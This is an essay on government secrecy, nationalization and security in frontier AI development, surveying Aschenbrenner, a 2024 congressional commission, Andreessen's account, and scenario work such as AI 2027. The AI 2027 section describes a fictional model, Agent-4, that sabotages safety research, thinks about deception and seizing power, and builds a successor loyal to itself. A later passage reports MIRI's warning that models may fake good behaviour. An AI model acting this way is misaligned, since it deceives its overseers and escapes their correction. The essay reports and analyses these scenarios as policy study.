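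Aschenbrenner expected companies' own security to stop working once China made stealing AI its top priority. A security expert had told him that China would then probably get the model weights even if companies did everything they could, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%. Aschenbrenner wanted data centres with no connection to outside networks and the physical security of a military base. Researchers would hold clearances, work in SCIFs (the sealed rooms the government uses for its most sensitive secrets), and accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. The NSA or a similar agency would keep trying to break in to test the defences. He argued that the government had the necessary expertise and, unlike a company, could threaten to imprison people who leaked.

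In *The Project*, a later chapter, Aschenbrenner predicted that a government AGI project would begin by 2027 or 2028. He thought the government might nationalize the laboratories, taking ownership or direct control, but that it would not have to. He imagined a relationship like the one between the Defense Department and Boeing, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the cloud companies. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Civilian products would come later, as Boeing's airliners followed its bombers. He called this a forecast, but he also thought it was the only sane option.

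Aschenbrenner did not work out the legal details. If a joint venture worked under defence contracts, the executive order on classification could cover its methods. Officials could then classify a training method much as they classify the design of a bomber, and Aschenbrenner thought the country should treat it that way.

Aschenbrenner also cited the story that the German bomb project failed because Fermi did not publish his graphite measurement. This example is weaker than he thought, because German graphite was too impure for a good reactor.

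A year later, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) made a more limited version of the case in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, published on the website War on the Rocks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed a law requiring laboratories to disclose their safety tests and their plans for reducing risks. Arnold supported disclosure and had written at length about the harm that government secrecy does, but he objected that disclosure does nothing to keep out Chinese intelligence. He argued that laboratories resembled private nuclear facilities but that the government was treating them like ordinary businesses.

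Arnold doubted that the country needed a full Manhattan Project for AI, which a congressional commission had recommended. He proposed to regulate models according to their danger:

- Low-risk models would stay unregulated, apart from some minimal public disclosure.
- Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish information and run safety evaluations, while the state enforced secrecy for especially sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms.
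- High-risk models would fall under a new classification system that made both the models and the methods for building them state secrets. Staff would need clearances, and the government would audit the data centres.

A task force of laboratory executives, independent scientists and security officials would set the boundaries between tiers, using criteria such as a model's ability to plan and to make decisions on its own. Those criteria describe finished models, so officials would still have to guess which new methods belonged in the top tier.

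Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, addressed the same tension in testimony to Congress in 2025. Toner, who had served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, argued that the government has equally critical interests in protecting leading AI companies' trade secrets and in monitoring what those companies are building, and that it could pursue both at once. On this view, the government needs access to what happens inside the laboratories, but the companies can still own their insights.

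### Would rivals find the same things anyway?

Secrecy achieves less if Chinese laboratories can make the same discoveries themselves. Aschenbrenner expected freely available models to find it much harder to compete once the leading laboratories stopped publishing. In *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, a forum post written partly with AI, Edison (2026) put the best models from DeepSeek and its Chinese competitor Qwen three to six months behind the leading American ones in June 2026, and credited them with real innovations in design. Edison concluded that a lockdown delays competitors but does not stop them from developing the technology.

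MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also suggests that secrets lose their value fast. It estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 every year. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the computing power could match a new model in seven to ten months, compared with two years at Aschenbrenner's rate. But the estimate covers all efficient models, whether their developers invented the methods, read about them, stole them or distilled another company's model. Better security would slow some of those routes.

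Aschenbrenner could also accept that secrecy only delays rivals, because he wanted the delay. He argued that the United States could stop for six months to make sure a dangerous model was safe if it had a lead of one or two years, but not if its lead was one or two months. Chinese laboratories reached Edison's three-to-six-month gap without facing the government-grade security that Aschenbrenner proposed, so a lockdown might have made the gap longer. The real disagreement is over whether the gap could have grown to a year or more, and nobody has good evidence on that.

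Selling a model can also expose it to theft. Sella Nevo, who led an earlier RAND report on protecting weights, told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and prevent attackers from extracting sensitive information, including its weights. A country that wanted to keep its lead might have to keep its best models off the market as well as hide the methods behind them.

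### Foreign researchers

By one measure, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China. Government investigators may be unable to complete background checks on many people with family and friends there. A researcher who fails the check would still remember what they had already learned, and might take a job in Beijing.

Others might refuse to apply. Dean Ball, a policy researcher at George Mason University, predicted that top engineers would sooner join a startup than move to rural North Dakota. Merging the leading laboratories would leave engineers fewer places to work in the United States but would not affect their options abroad. Kannegieter (2024) added in *AI Timelines and National Security* that nationalizing laboratories or restricting foreign researchers could stifle the collaboration that safety work needs.

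Nevo answered that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. Most people at a laboratory don't need to read the full weights of its best model, so most would never have to work in a SCIF. Similarly, Aschenbrenner thought only dozens of people at a laboratory needed the details of a given breakthrough, even if many more had to know the general idea.

Locking down laboratories protects model weights better than it protects research insights. The 2026 RAND report, which Nevo co-wrote, warns that protecting insights requires broader restrictions on daily work, because insights appear in so many conversations and documents. Sometimes the general idea is most of the secret, as with the rule for balancing model size and data. A secret programme can employ foreigners, as the Manhattan Project did with the immigrants Szilard and Fermi. An AI project that turned away everyone born in China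 would give up far more of its field's talent than the Manhattan Project did.

### The cost of compartments

Researchers make progress partly by talking to each other. If they can't ask what another team has tried, they may repeat its failed experiments or miss that the two teams' results fit together. Something similar happened in wartime Germany, where Bothe apparently never learned directly that a colleague had found the impurity in his graphite.

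Aschenbrenner accepted that security would slow research but thought the protection justified the delay. He argued that an American programme that ran at 90% of its normal speed and kept its results would be better off than one that ran at full speed and immediately lost everything to China. A laboratory might resist slowing down by 10% alone, because it would fall behind its competitors, so he wanted all of them to accept the same restrictions. He also thought tightening security gradually would be less disruptive than imposing the strictest rules in a crisis.

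His comparison assumes that the slowdown is small and that China depends heavily on theft. Suppose Chinese laboratories could move at 80% of the normal American speed without stealing anything. If security slowed American laboratories to 90%, their lead would still grow, but only half as fast as it would with no slowdown. If it slowed them to 70%, their lead would shrink. Aschenbrenner thought China was much further behind than this example supposes. The RAND researchers expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply when laboratories protect insights than when they protect weights, though they don't settle the matter.

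### Safety behind closed doors

Aschenbrenner thought AI could not be developed safely without security, because anyone who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards, and a laboratory with a rival close behind would have no time for caution. He also thought the companies had shown neither the competence nor the seriousness to handle superintelligence.

Locking down a laboratory also keeps out people who might notice a mistake. An outside scientist cannot find a flaw in a training method they have never seen. Inside the laboratory, strict compartments could prevent a safety researcher who is testing a model from learning how another team trained it.

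Toner and Arnold offer a partial reply. Government monitors could inspect a laboratory without publishing what they found, and under Arnold's scheme the developers of less dangerous models would still disclose information. This would provide an outside check on a laboratory as long as it remained privately run. In Aschenbrenner's project, the government would be supervising work on which its military position depended, and its inspectors would have to be willing to recommend a delay during a race.

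Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, objected that treating AI as a matter of national security helps to create the dangerous race that Aschenbrenner claimed only to describe. Aschenbrenner thought the race was coming anyway, and he considered a treaty too fragile because either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it. But he also wrote that China probably did not yet grasp how important AGI was, and called this the saving grace of America's poor security. Moving several hundred well-known researchers to a guarded site would probably alert China to that importance, just as Flerov had inferred that the Allies were building a bomb when their physicists stopped publishing.

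### How much the public would know

Aschenbrenner guessed that a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was about to happen. The leading laboratories had already stopped publishing their main advances. He joked that they shared their work with Chinese researchers but not American ones.

In a footnote to *The Project*, Aschenbrenner observed that neither Congress nor even the vice president had known about the Manhattan Project. He thought the country probably shouldn't repeat that, and suggested that the Senate confirm the AI project's most important officials. The chapter contains no similar proposal for keeping the public informed.

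If the government kept AI models in a SCIF, outside observers could no longer make the kind of price comparison that Aschenbrenner used in his own estimates. Because the laboratories kept their efficiency figures private, he worked partly from prices. In 2024 Google charged 57 to 85 times less for Gemini 1.5 Flash than OpenAI had originally charged for GPT-4, and the two models performed about equally well on some reasoning tests. The comparison was crude, since prices also reflect profit margins and competition, but anyone could make it.

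Aschenbrenner expected developers to keep releasing open models a couple of years behind the frontier. At the growth rates he gave for computing power and efficiency, two years is a roughly hundredfold difference in effective compute. During the year when he thought automated researchers might do a decade's work, the public would still be seeing models from before that year began.

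## Washington in 2024: a Manhattan Project for AI and a reported threat to classify mathematics

Five months after Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project, a congressional commission asked Congress to start one. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme, a name that suggested secrecy to some readers, although the commission did not ask for the research to be secret. In the same year, the investor Marc Andreessen said that officials in the Biden White House had told him they could classify the mathematics behind AI. His account rests on what he and his business partner remember of the conversation.

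### What the commission recommended

Congress created the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. Its twelve members hold hearings and write an annual report, but they can only advise. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve voted to approve, makes 32 recommendations. The first is that Congress "establish and fund" a programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

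The report defines AGI as systems that are as good as or better than people across all cognitive domains, and adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would meet the first condition but not the second, so it is unclear what the programme would have to build.

The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the money to pay for them. Congress usually funds agencies a year at a time, so a longer commitment would make it less risky for a company to build a large data centre for the government. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted that the commission did not propose a budget.

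It also wanted the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of two priority levels under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Most defence contracts carry the lower rating, DO, which outranks ordinary commercial orders. The Pentagon reserves DX for its highest-priority programmes. A supplier must normally accept a rated order on its usual terms. If it cannot deliver everything on time, it must postpone lower-ranked orders, even those placed earlier.

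Suppose a factory can make ten large transformers a month. An electricity company has ordered ten for March, and an army base has placed a DO-rated order for four for the same month. In January the builder of an AI data centre places a DX-rated order for eight, also for March. The factory must now make the data centre's eight first and can give the army base only two in March. If no other orders arrive, the base gets its other two in April, and the electricity company gets eight in April and the last two in May.

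The factory must also put the rating on its orders for the steel and copper it needs, so the priority passes down the supply chain. The law protects the factory if the electricity company sues over the delay. But a DX rating does not provide money or add capacity, and all DX orders rank equally. If the Pentagon gave the rating to every chip and generator the AI industry wanted, other customers would wait longer, but the AI companies would still compete with each other.

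### Whether the text asks for secrecy

The recommendation does not mention classification, clearances or secrecy, though the commissioners explicitly asked for a classified assessment in the report's tenth recommendation, on how well US intelligence agencies could tell that China was preparing for war.

*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that contains the AGI recommendation, also proposes a ban on giving China-based investors board seats or information rights in strategic technology companies, because such investors can learn sensitive information about a startup's plans. The ban would protect a company's trade secrets without classifying them.

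The idea of a secret programme came mainly from the name "Manhattan Project". The Washington Times (2024) described the commission's model as the "secret World War II-era crash project", and some critics thought it significant that the commission had not chosen the Apollo programme. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, gave a different explanation in an interview with Axios in February 2025. He said the project would have to consist of contracts with AI companies, and that Apollo and the Manhattan Project had both been contracts with industry. The Manhattan Project was secret and the Apollo Moon landing was broadcast live, so the comparison does not show how open Kuiken wanted an AI project to be.

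The DX rating has a wartime precedent. In 1942, General Groves obtained AAA, then the highest priority rating, for the Manhattan Project.

Contracts could still lead to classification, because the executive order covers methods that a company develops for the government. Kuiken said the commission had left the form of the contracts to the executive branch, so executive officials would also have decided how much of the work to classify. The recommendation includes no guidance on that decision.

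The programme's existence would have been hard to hide, because suppliers at every level would have seen the rating on their orders, but the rating would not have revealed how far the work had got.

### Was China racing?

The commission justified the programme by citing competition with China, and one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence of this and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States build it.

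Lovely accepted that China wanted to lead the world in AI, a goal its government had set for 2030 in a 2017 plan. But the plan described a trillion-yuan industry and a system of AI laws, which sounded to him like ordinary industrial policy. He also found mistakes that made him doubt the commission's expertise, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

The chapter's findings support a more modest claim than Helberg's. The chapter says China has advanced rapidly and has many efforts to build advanced models, some led by the government, but it describes China's overall record in AI as mixed. It also concludes that the United States led in AI models and total computing power and, together with like-minded countries, in advanced chips.

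Some of Lovely's evidence was weak too. A plan from 2017 is little evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in late 2024, after ChatGPT had changed most people's expectations, and the commission could still be right about the importance of AGI despite confusing the names of products. DeepSeek's rapid progress became clear two months after the report came out, but a strong model from a private company is not evidence that the Chinese government had decided to race.

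Kuiken answered that the United States should not wait for such evidence. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on intelligence agencies to warn them. The CIA's mistake about the first Soviet bomb supports his view. Lovely pointed to the opposite mistake, overestimating a rival. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but new intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

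Kuiken's argument would justify the same programme whether or not China was racing, and the programme could lead China to start racing. Classifying the American work would make this problem worse, because Chinese analysts would have to guess at American progress and might also choose to assume the worst.

### Safety and sabotage

The recommendation includes no plan for keeping AGI under control. Critics noticed that the commission mentioned safety and testing for imported consumer goods but not for AI. When Axios asked whether humans could lose control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the US government had the technology than the Chinese government, and that the country would have to confront the risks along the way. His colleague Randall Schriver said that the Trump administration was not "completely allergic" to regulation, and that he would worry more about complacency about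 China.

Kuiken's reply makes sense if the main danger is a hostile government using AGI, but it does not help if the danger is that nobody can control the system, because it then matters much less which country built it. A programme designed to win a race would also have less time to find out which danger was more serious.

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, raised a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that a Manhattan Project for AI assumes rivals would accept either permanent inferiority or the risk that the winner would lose control of its AI. They expected rivals to sabotage the project instead.

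They wrote that a state might first spy on a rival's project, then covertly hack it to spoil its training runs, then openly attack its power supply or data centres, and as a last resort bomb them. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Neither side would seek dominance because each would expect the other to sabotage the attempt.

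The three authors favoured some secrecy. They wanted governments to track advanced chips and protect model weights so that terrorists could not get them. But their theory also requires each country to see roughly what the other is doing. A government that cannot tell whether its rival is a month or three years from superintelligence may strike too early, or realise too late that it should have struck. Classifying training runs and test results would remove some of the evidence governments need to judge how close a rival is.

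The standoff may well be unstable. AI progress has no obvious equivalent of a nuclear test to show that a rival has crossed a line. A country could spread its training over many sites, and bombing a data centre would not destroy an algorithmic insight. Sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent. Supporters of a government project, such as Aschenbrenner, could accept the warning about sabotage and conclude only that the project needs better defences.

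### What came of the recommendation

At the time of the interview, Axios reported that Congress was mostly busy with its budget bill but that work on specific legislation would probably pick up. The annual defence bill that Congress passed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The committee was to forecast how the technology would develop and propose how the military should adopt and govern it, which is far short of a programme to build it.

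The commission then moved on to other concerns. Its 2025 report proposed a national "Quantum First" goal for 2030, with code-breaking among the intended uses of quantum computers. In March 2026 its staff repeated the definition of AGI in *Two Loops*, a paper about a different kind of competition. It argues that freely available Chinese models need less computing power to run, which lets Chinese factories use AI widely and collect industrial data that nobody else has. If China can gain an advantage that way, controls on training chips may not stop it, and classifying American training methods presumably would not either.

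President Trump used the same comparison in a November 2025 executive order launching the Genesis Mission. The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but its purpose is to use AI for science, not to build AGI. It directs the Department of Energy, which grew partly out of the wartime bomb programme, to combine its supercomputers with the government's large scientific datasets. Researchers would use the combined system to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments.

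Some of that data is sensitive, so the order requires the system to meet existing classification and cybersecurity rules and directs the department to vet outside users. It also calls for policies on who owns inventions and how partners can protect their trade secrets. A university chemist might need approval to use this shared scientific facility, but the order does not make a private laboratory's training methods secret.

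### Andreessen's account

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. In July 2024 they recorded a podcast explaining why they supported Trump for president. One reason was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report on their largest training runs. They thought the order would lead to a few big companies controlling AI.

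According to Fortune, the two men had told officials that regulating AI as a technology, rather than regulating its uses, might mean banning some kinds of mathematics. In what Andreessen called their "verbatim" reply, the officials said that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era, that the research had vanished, and that the government could do the same for AI. They said they would classify "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction".

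Andreessen said he could not tolerate the idea of linear algebra becoming a state secret. Neural networks constantly use linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Universities teach it to first-year students, so nobody could make it secret now. The example was his own, and an official might have meant something much narrower, such as an unpublished method for training models.

He told the story again in December 2024 on a podcast from The Free Press. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* discloses that he and his wife were small early investors in the media company. This time the threat was conditional, with the officials saying they would do to the mathematics of AI what the government had done to physics "if we decide we need to". A New York Times interview in January 2025, quoted at length in Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how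 Silicon Valley culture is changing*, includes a similar condition and dates the trip to Washington to May 2024.

In the July version, officials intended to classify any mathematics they disliked, while in the later versions this was a power they might use in an emergency. Andreessen's wording also changed enough that he cannot have been quoting the officials exactly each time, though people often remember the gist of a conversation better than the words.

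His account of the government's plans for the industry changed too. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes Horowitz complaining on the July podcast that the White House thought it could predict the market, expecting that startups would not matter and that only a few companies would be able to field big models. In November, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*, Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials had said they would not permit AI startups to succeed. He added that there would be two or three companies under government control, and that the matter was "already finished".

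### What else supports the story

Horowitz is the only other participant known to have described the exchange. He gave his version in February 2026, in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026). He recalled that he raised the point himself by arguing that restricting AI models means outlawing some kind of mathematics, and that one White House official answered, "Yes, we can do that." The official said that the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of the work was still classified.

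Horowitz's account supports Andreessen's on the main point, that an official cited nuclear secrecy as a precedent for AI. But Horowitz is Andreessen's partner, shares his financial interests and was speaking almost two years later. His version is also the mildest. In it, the official claims only that the government could restrict the mathematics, in reply to a suggestion that it couldn't.

Other records confirm that the men had access to the White House, but not what anyone there told them. Axios (2024) reported that Horowitz met White House officials in early 2024, some months before the trip Andreessen described. On the July podcast, Horowitz listed the people they had met, including Biden's chief of staff, his national security adviser and the commerce secretary. None of the versions attributes the remark to a named official or cites a recording or document.

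In December 2024, Bari Weiss, who had interviewed Andreessen for The Free Press, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the supposed plan to let a few companies build AI under government control. "I don't think it's true," he said, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said he had been in a room with the administration and other companies and had never heard anything like it. He also doubted the administration was competent enough to carry out such a plan.

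Altman's denial is limited evidence because he may not have attended the same meetings, his company would probably have been among those to benefit from the alleged plan, and Fox Business does not quote him on the classification of mathematics. Andreessen had reasons to dramatize his account. He was campaigning against AI regulation and had argued since at least March 2024 that AI is mathematics and not like nuclear weapons. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) describes the public quarrel in which he made that argument.

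The administration's public position also fits the milder versions better. On 30 July 2024, two weeks after the podcast, the Commerce Department advised against restricting open models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. Fortune (2024) reported that the department saw no need for restrictions "right now". The government would have been unlikely to publish that advice if it had already decided to end open development, but it might have if it was keeping that option for later.

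The simplest explanation is that an official, told that nobody can regulate mathematics, replied that the government had once classified physics and could do something similar again. Such a remark from a senior official would be revealing, but it is not evidence of a plan. It would also exaggerate the precedent, because nuclear weapons research continued among people with security clearances after the government classified it, and officials cannot extend the born secret rule to AI on their own.

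In March 2026, during a dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks reposted a clip of Andreessen's December interview and commented "True" (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). Sacks did not claim to have been at the meeting, and the report mentions no new evidence.

By that June, Techdirt was accusing Andreessen and Horowitz of ignoring a Trump administration that had gone further than Biden's by making companies withdraw or limit their most capable models. Those measures restricted the use of finished models, not research. The clearance rules the NSA was considering in December 2026 are closer to what Andreessen described, since cryptography is largely a branch of mathematics.

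## Scenarios in which the government takes over AI development

Andreessen said Biden's officials expected two or three AI companies to survive under government control, but he did not explain what form that control would take. The question came up again in early 2026, when the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over military use of its AI. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the dispute brought nationalization to public attention, but the term "can obscure as much as it clarifies". The government could own a laboratory outright, merge the leading laboratories into one project that it runs with the companies, or leave them private and control them through contracts, clearances and oversight.

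### Ownership, merger and soft nationalization

If the government bought Meta's AI laboratory, it would own the training recipe behind Muse Spark and could classify it. Ownership would make secrecy easy but would not require it, so a state-owned laboratory could still publish papers and sell a chatbot.

Buying one laboratory does not stop others from finding the same method. *Soft Nationalization* (2024), by the research group Convergence Analysis, describes a scenario in which a biotech startup's AI technique for developing vaccines also makes it easy to design extremely lethal viruses. More than a hundred laboratories could build the viruses from the designs. The government buys the startup, but it also has to ban private research into similar techniques.

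A merged project need not involve a purchase, as in Aschenbrenner's proposed joint venture. Such a project would probably need a lot of secrecy, because the usual reason for merging is to protect a lead over China. Its researchers would need clearances and guarded sites, and they could not publish their methods. The project could still release its test results, or let companies sell products built on its models.

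Convergence Analysis thought the government would most likely leave the companies in private hands and tighten its control step by step, which it called soft nationalization. It listed thirteen sets of measures, including monitoring a laboratory's daily operations, restricting its customers and buying its shares. Most of these need little secrecy, since the government can openly limit a company's customers or computing power. Two sets directly concern secrecy, as the government could control the classification or distribution of a company's research and restrict what key employees disclose and whom they work for. In extreme cases it could require them to work for the government. Under such controls, a company might have one team with clearances working on a classified model while the rest of its staff sold ordinary software.

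The group gave reasons to doubt that the government would take full ownership. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than a trillion dollars, and such companies' AI laboratories were closely integrated with the rest of their business. Taking the laboratories would wreck the companies' long-term plans and provoke a huge legal and political fight. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would find a way around such obstacles. One of the group's researchers answered that owning AI is different from controlling it, and that officials probably want only certain kinds of control, such as over weapons development and what reaches China.

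If that is right, the public may find it hard to tell when a takeover has happened. Unlike a purchase, a series of contract amendments has no single date or price, and some of the amendments could be secret.

### AI 2027: who knows what

The most detailed account of how a takeover might unfold is the fictional scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which follows an American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as they build superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. His co-author Eli Lifland said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and accepted that particular details might be unlikely. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human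 AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also estimated from a study of Anthropic that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the story's schedule.

OpenBrain uses each model to help build the next, so its best models are worth more to it as researchers than as products. AI safety researchers had long warned that a company might use such models internally and speed up research until people could no longer follow it. OpenBrain cites this danger as a reason not to tell the public what its models can do. The gap between what the company has and what the public knows about widens with each generation.

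| Model | Ready inside OpenBrain | Who knows of it at first | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | The company and some officials | The model itself, in early 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 200 employees, 50 officials and several Chinese spies | Competitors' models that come close to it, in July 2027 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | A small circle, including the president by May | A cheaper and weaker version, in July 2027 |
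| Agent-4 | September 2027 | A small circle | News of its existence from a leak, in October 2027 |

The public is never very far behind in calendar time, but as research speeds up, the same delay hides more progress. Agent-2 triples the pace at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms, so a six-month delay hides work that would once have taken eighteen months. By September, Agent-4 is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a one-month delay hides about four years' worth.

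Most experts, politicians and journalists in the story underestimate the pace of AI progress even before the leak. Kokotajlo and his co-authors blame this partly on secrecy and partly on the truth sounding like science fiction, so more openness would not have informed everyone. When OpenBrain announces in July that it has achieved AGI and puts a version of Agent-3 on sale, people argue about what this means, and sceptics point to the things the model still can't do.

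### How security tightens

In early 2026, OpenBrain has the security of a typical fast-growing technology company. Late that year, the Defense Department starts hiring the company directly, under a contract with the DX priority rating that the congressional commission had recommended. OpenBrain announces the contract without drawing attention to it.

In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain shows its Agent-2 model to officials in February 2027. Someone mentions nationalization, but technology executives who advise the president tell him it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's government contract. These requirements come too late to stop China from stealing the model's weights. After the theft, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team.

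By May, officials are satisfied that the weights are safe, but they still worry about algorithmic secrets. They require clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect political views, and some who sympathize with concerns about AI safety, because they might become whistleblowers. One spy keeps passing secrets to Beijing until August, when the government starts wiretapping employees and catches the spy.

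Allies learn little more than the public. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before deploying them, but it counts only a release outside the company as deployment. It can therefore use a model internally for months without showing it to the institute.

OpenBrain remains a private company throughout this period. The government controls it by amending a contract, much as Convergence Analysis predicted. This is enough to impose security clearances and wiretaps, and to limit knowledge of what the models can do to a small group.

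### What the leak changes

In September OpenBrain's monitoring finds signs that Agent-4 is working against its developers. When engineers add random noise to the model, it does better on some safety research, as if it had been subtly sabotaging the work. Tools that read its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and taking power, even during unrelated tasks. Safety researchers describe the evidence in a memo, which someone leaks to *The New York Times* in October.

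This is how the public first hears of Agent-4. Congress subpoenas executives and officials, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Allied governments are furious that they have been shown only obsolete models. The White House, already alarmed, puts officials on a joint Oversight Committee with the company's leaders and tells the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control but no longer is.

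The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and "AI 2027" has an ending for each decision. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, the successor wins the government's trust, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone. In the other, public pressure and their own fears lead the members to vote 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise as before. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier work, catch the copies contradicting one another, and persuade the company to shut the model down.

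The leak comes before both endings, so it does not determine which one follows. It brings people outside the project into a decision that insiders would otherwise have made alone, and in the better ending it leads the project to admit the outside researchers. The leak is also an optimistic assumption. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it "very plausible" that a company would fail to catch a model like Agent-4, in which case there would be no memo to leak.

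In AI 2027, the laboratories merge only in the ending where the committee slows down. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's supply rises from 20% to 50%. AI 2027 calls this "soft nationalization", though it is closer to a single merged project than to what Convergence Analysis meant by the term.

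A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, including the president, now controls the project. Some of them privately imagine using it to take over the world. To stop one another from plotting, they agree that all members may read each other's conversations with the models. Before the 2028 election they decide to give both major parties equal access to the AI's advice, partly on principle and partly because somebody might otherwise talk to the press. Even in the hopeful ending, the threat of a leak provides some of the restraint that courts and elections normally would.

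### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organization Forethought, compares a single merged project with several separate ones in terms of racing, information security and the concentration of power.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, but Forethought suggested the benefit might be modest, because teams inside a single project can still compete and regulation could slow a race between separate companies. Competition also helps safety in some ways. Companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

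A government takeover could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. Pooling the West's chips might extend the lead and allow more time for safety checks. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories, and a large government project might be slow and bureaucratic. The United States might also find it harder to use its lead to pause development after justifying the project as a way to beat China.

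A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to the government's security expertise. But it would also be a more tempting target, and China might attack it earlier and harder. A big enough project could have as many employees and buildings to protect as several companies combined. Forethought therefore expected a merger to do more to keep models away from terrorists and weaker states than from China. It also saw no reason in principle why the government could not secure several projects, though it acknowledged having no special expertise in security.

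Forethought's main worry was that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor to match its models, and no commercial pressure to sell its best ones. It would also work more closely with the government, because a president can pay far more attention to one project than to five. These conditions would make it easier for a small group to keep the strongest AI for themselves or train it to be secretly loyal to them. Fewer people outside the group would have the technical knowledge to expose this. In the worst case, the group could use the AI to seize power permanently.

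Rules could reduce this danger, for instance by limiting the project to training and testing models while private companies adapted them and sold access. Forethought doubted that such rules would last. A company has to sell its products or go bankrupt, but a monopoly would share its models only while the policy required it, and the people in charge might be powerful enough to change the policy.

Forethought found it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad overall, but guessed that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power. It thought that how well a project was run mattered more than the number of projects. It also did not think a merger was inevitable. For example, if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and each still cover its costs.

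One of its suggestions for keeping several projects going would also limit secrecy. The leading developer would have to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. At the growth rates Aschenbrenner assumed, a tenfold difference is about a year of progress, so competitors would always have a model roughly a year behind the frontier. If research sped up as it does in *AI 2027*, they would be only weeks behind.

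*The International AGI Project Series* (2026), later work by Forethought, explores a different answer to the problem of power: several governments developing AGI together. A joint project would at least have insiders from more than one government, any of whom might object to what the others were doing. Forethought described most of the series as unfinished research that it did not plan to continue.

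### A US national project

Barnett and Scher of MIRI are more strongly opposed in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They believe that superintelligence built soon would by default escape human control and probably cause human extinction. They consider a US national project in which the government takes increasing control of AI development, by merging the laboratories or backing one of them, and races for a decisive military advantage over every other country.

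Their main objection is to racing, which they say "sets us up to solve only the easiest problems". A project in a hurry has little time for caution and is less likely to notice problems. It will never solve a safety problem that takes ten years to solve, and it may miss one that takes months of careful testing to find. Advanced models may be able to fake good behaviour convincingly, so developers might not know that they had built a dangerous one.

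They rated the risk of misuse as low under the national project, since a government could keep dangerous models away from terrorists, and high under today's private development. They rated the risks of war and of a bad regime becoming permanently entrenched as high under the national project and medium under private development. They considered the risk of losing control high in both cases. They would prefer an international agreement to halt the most dangerous work.

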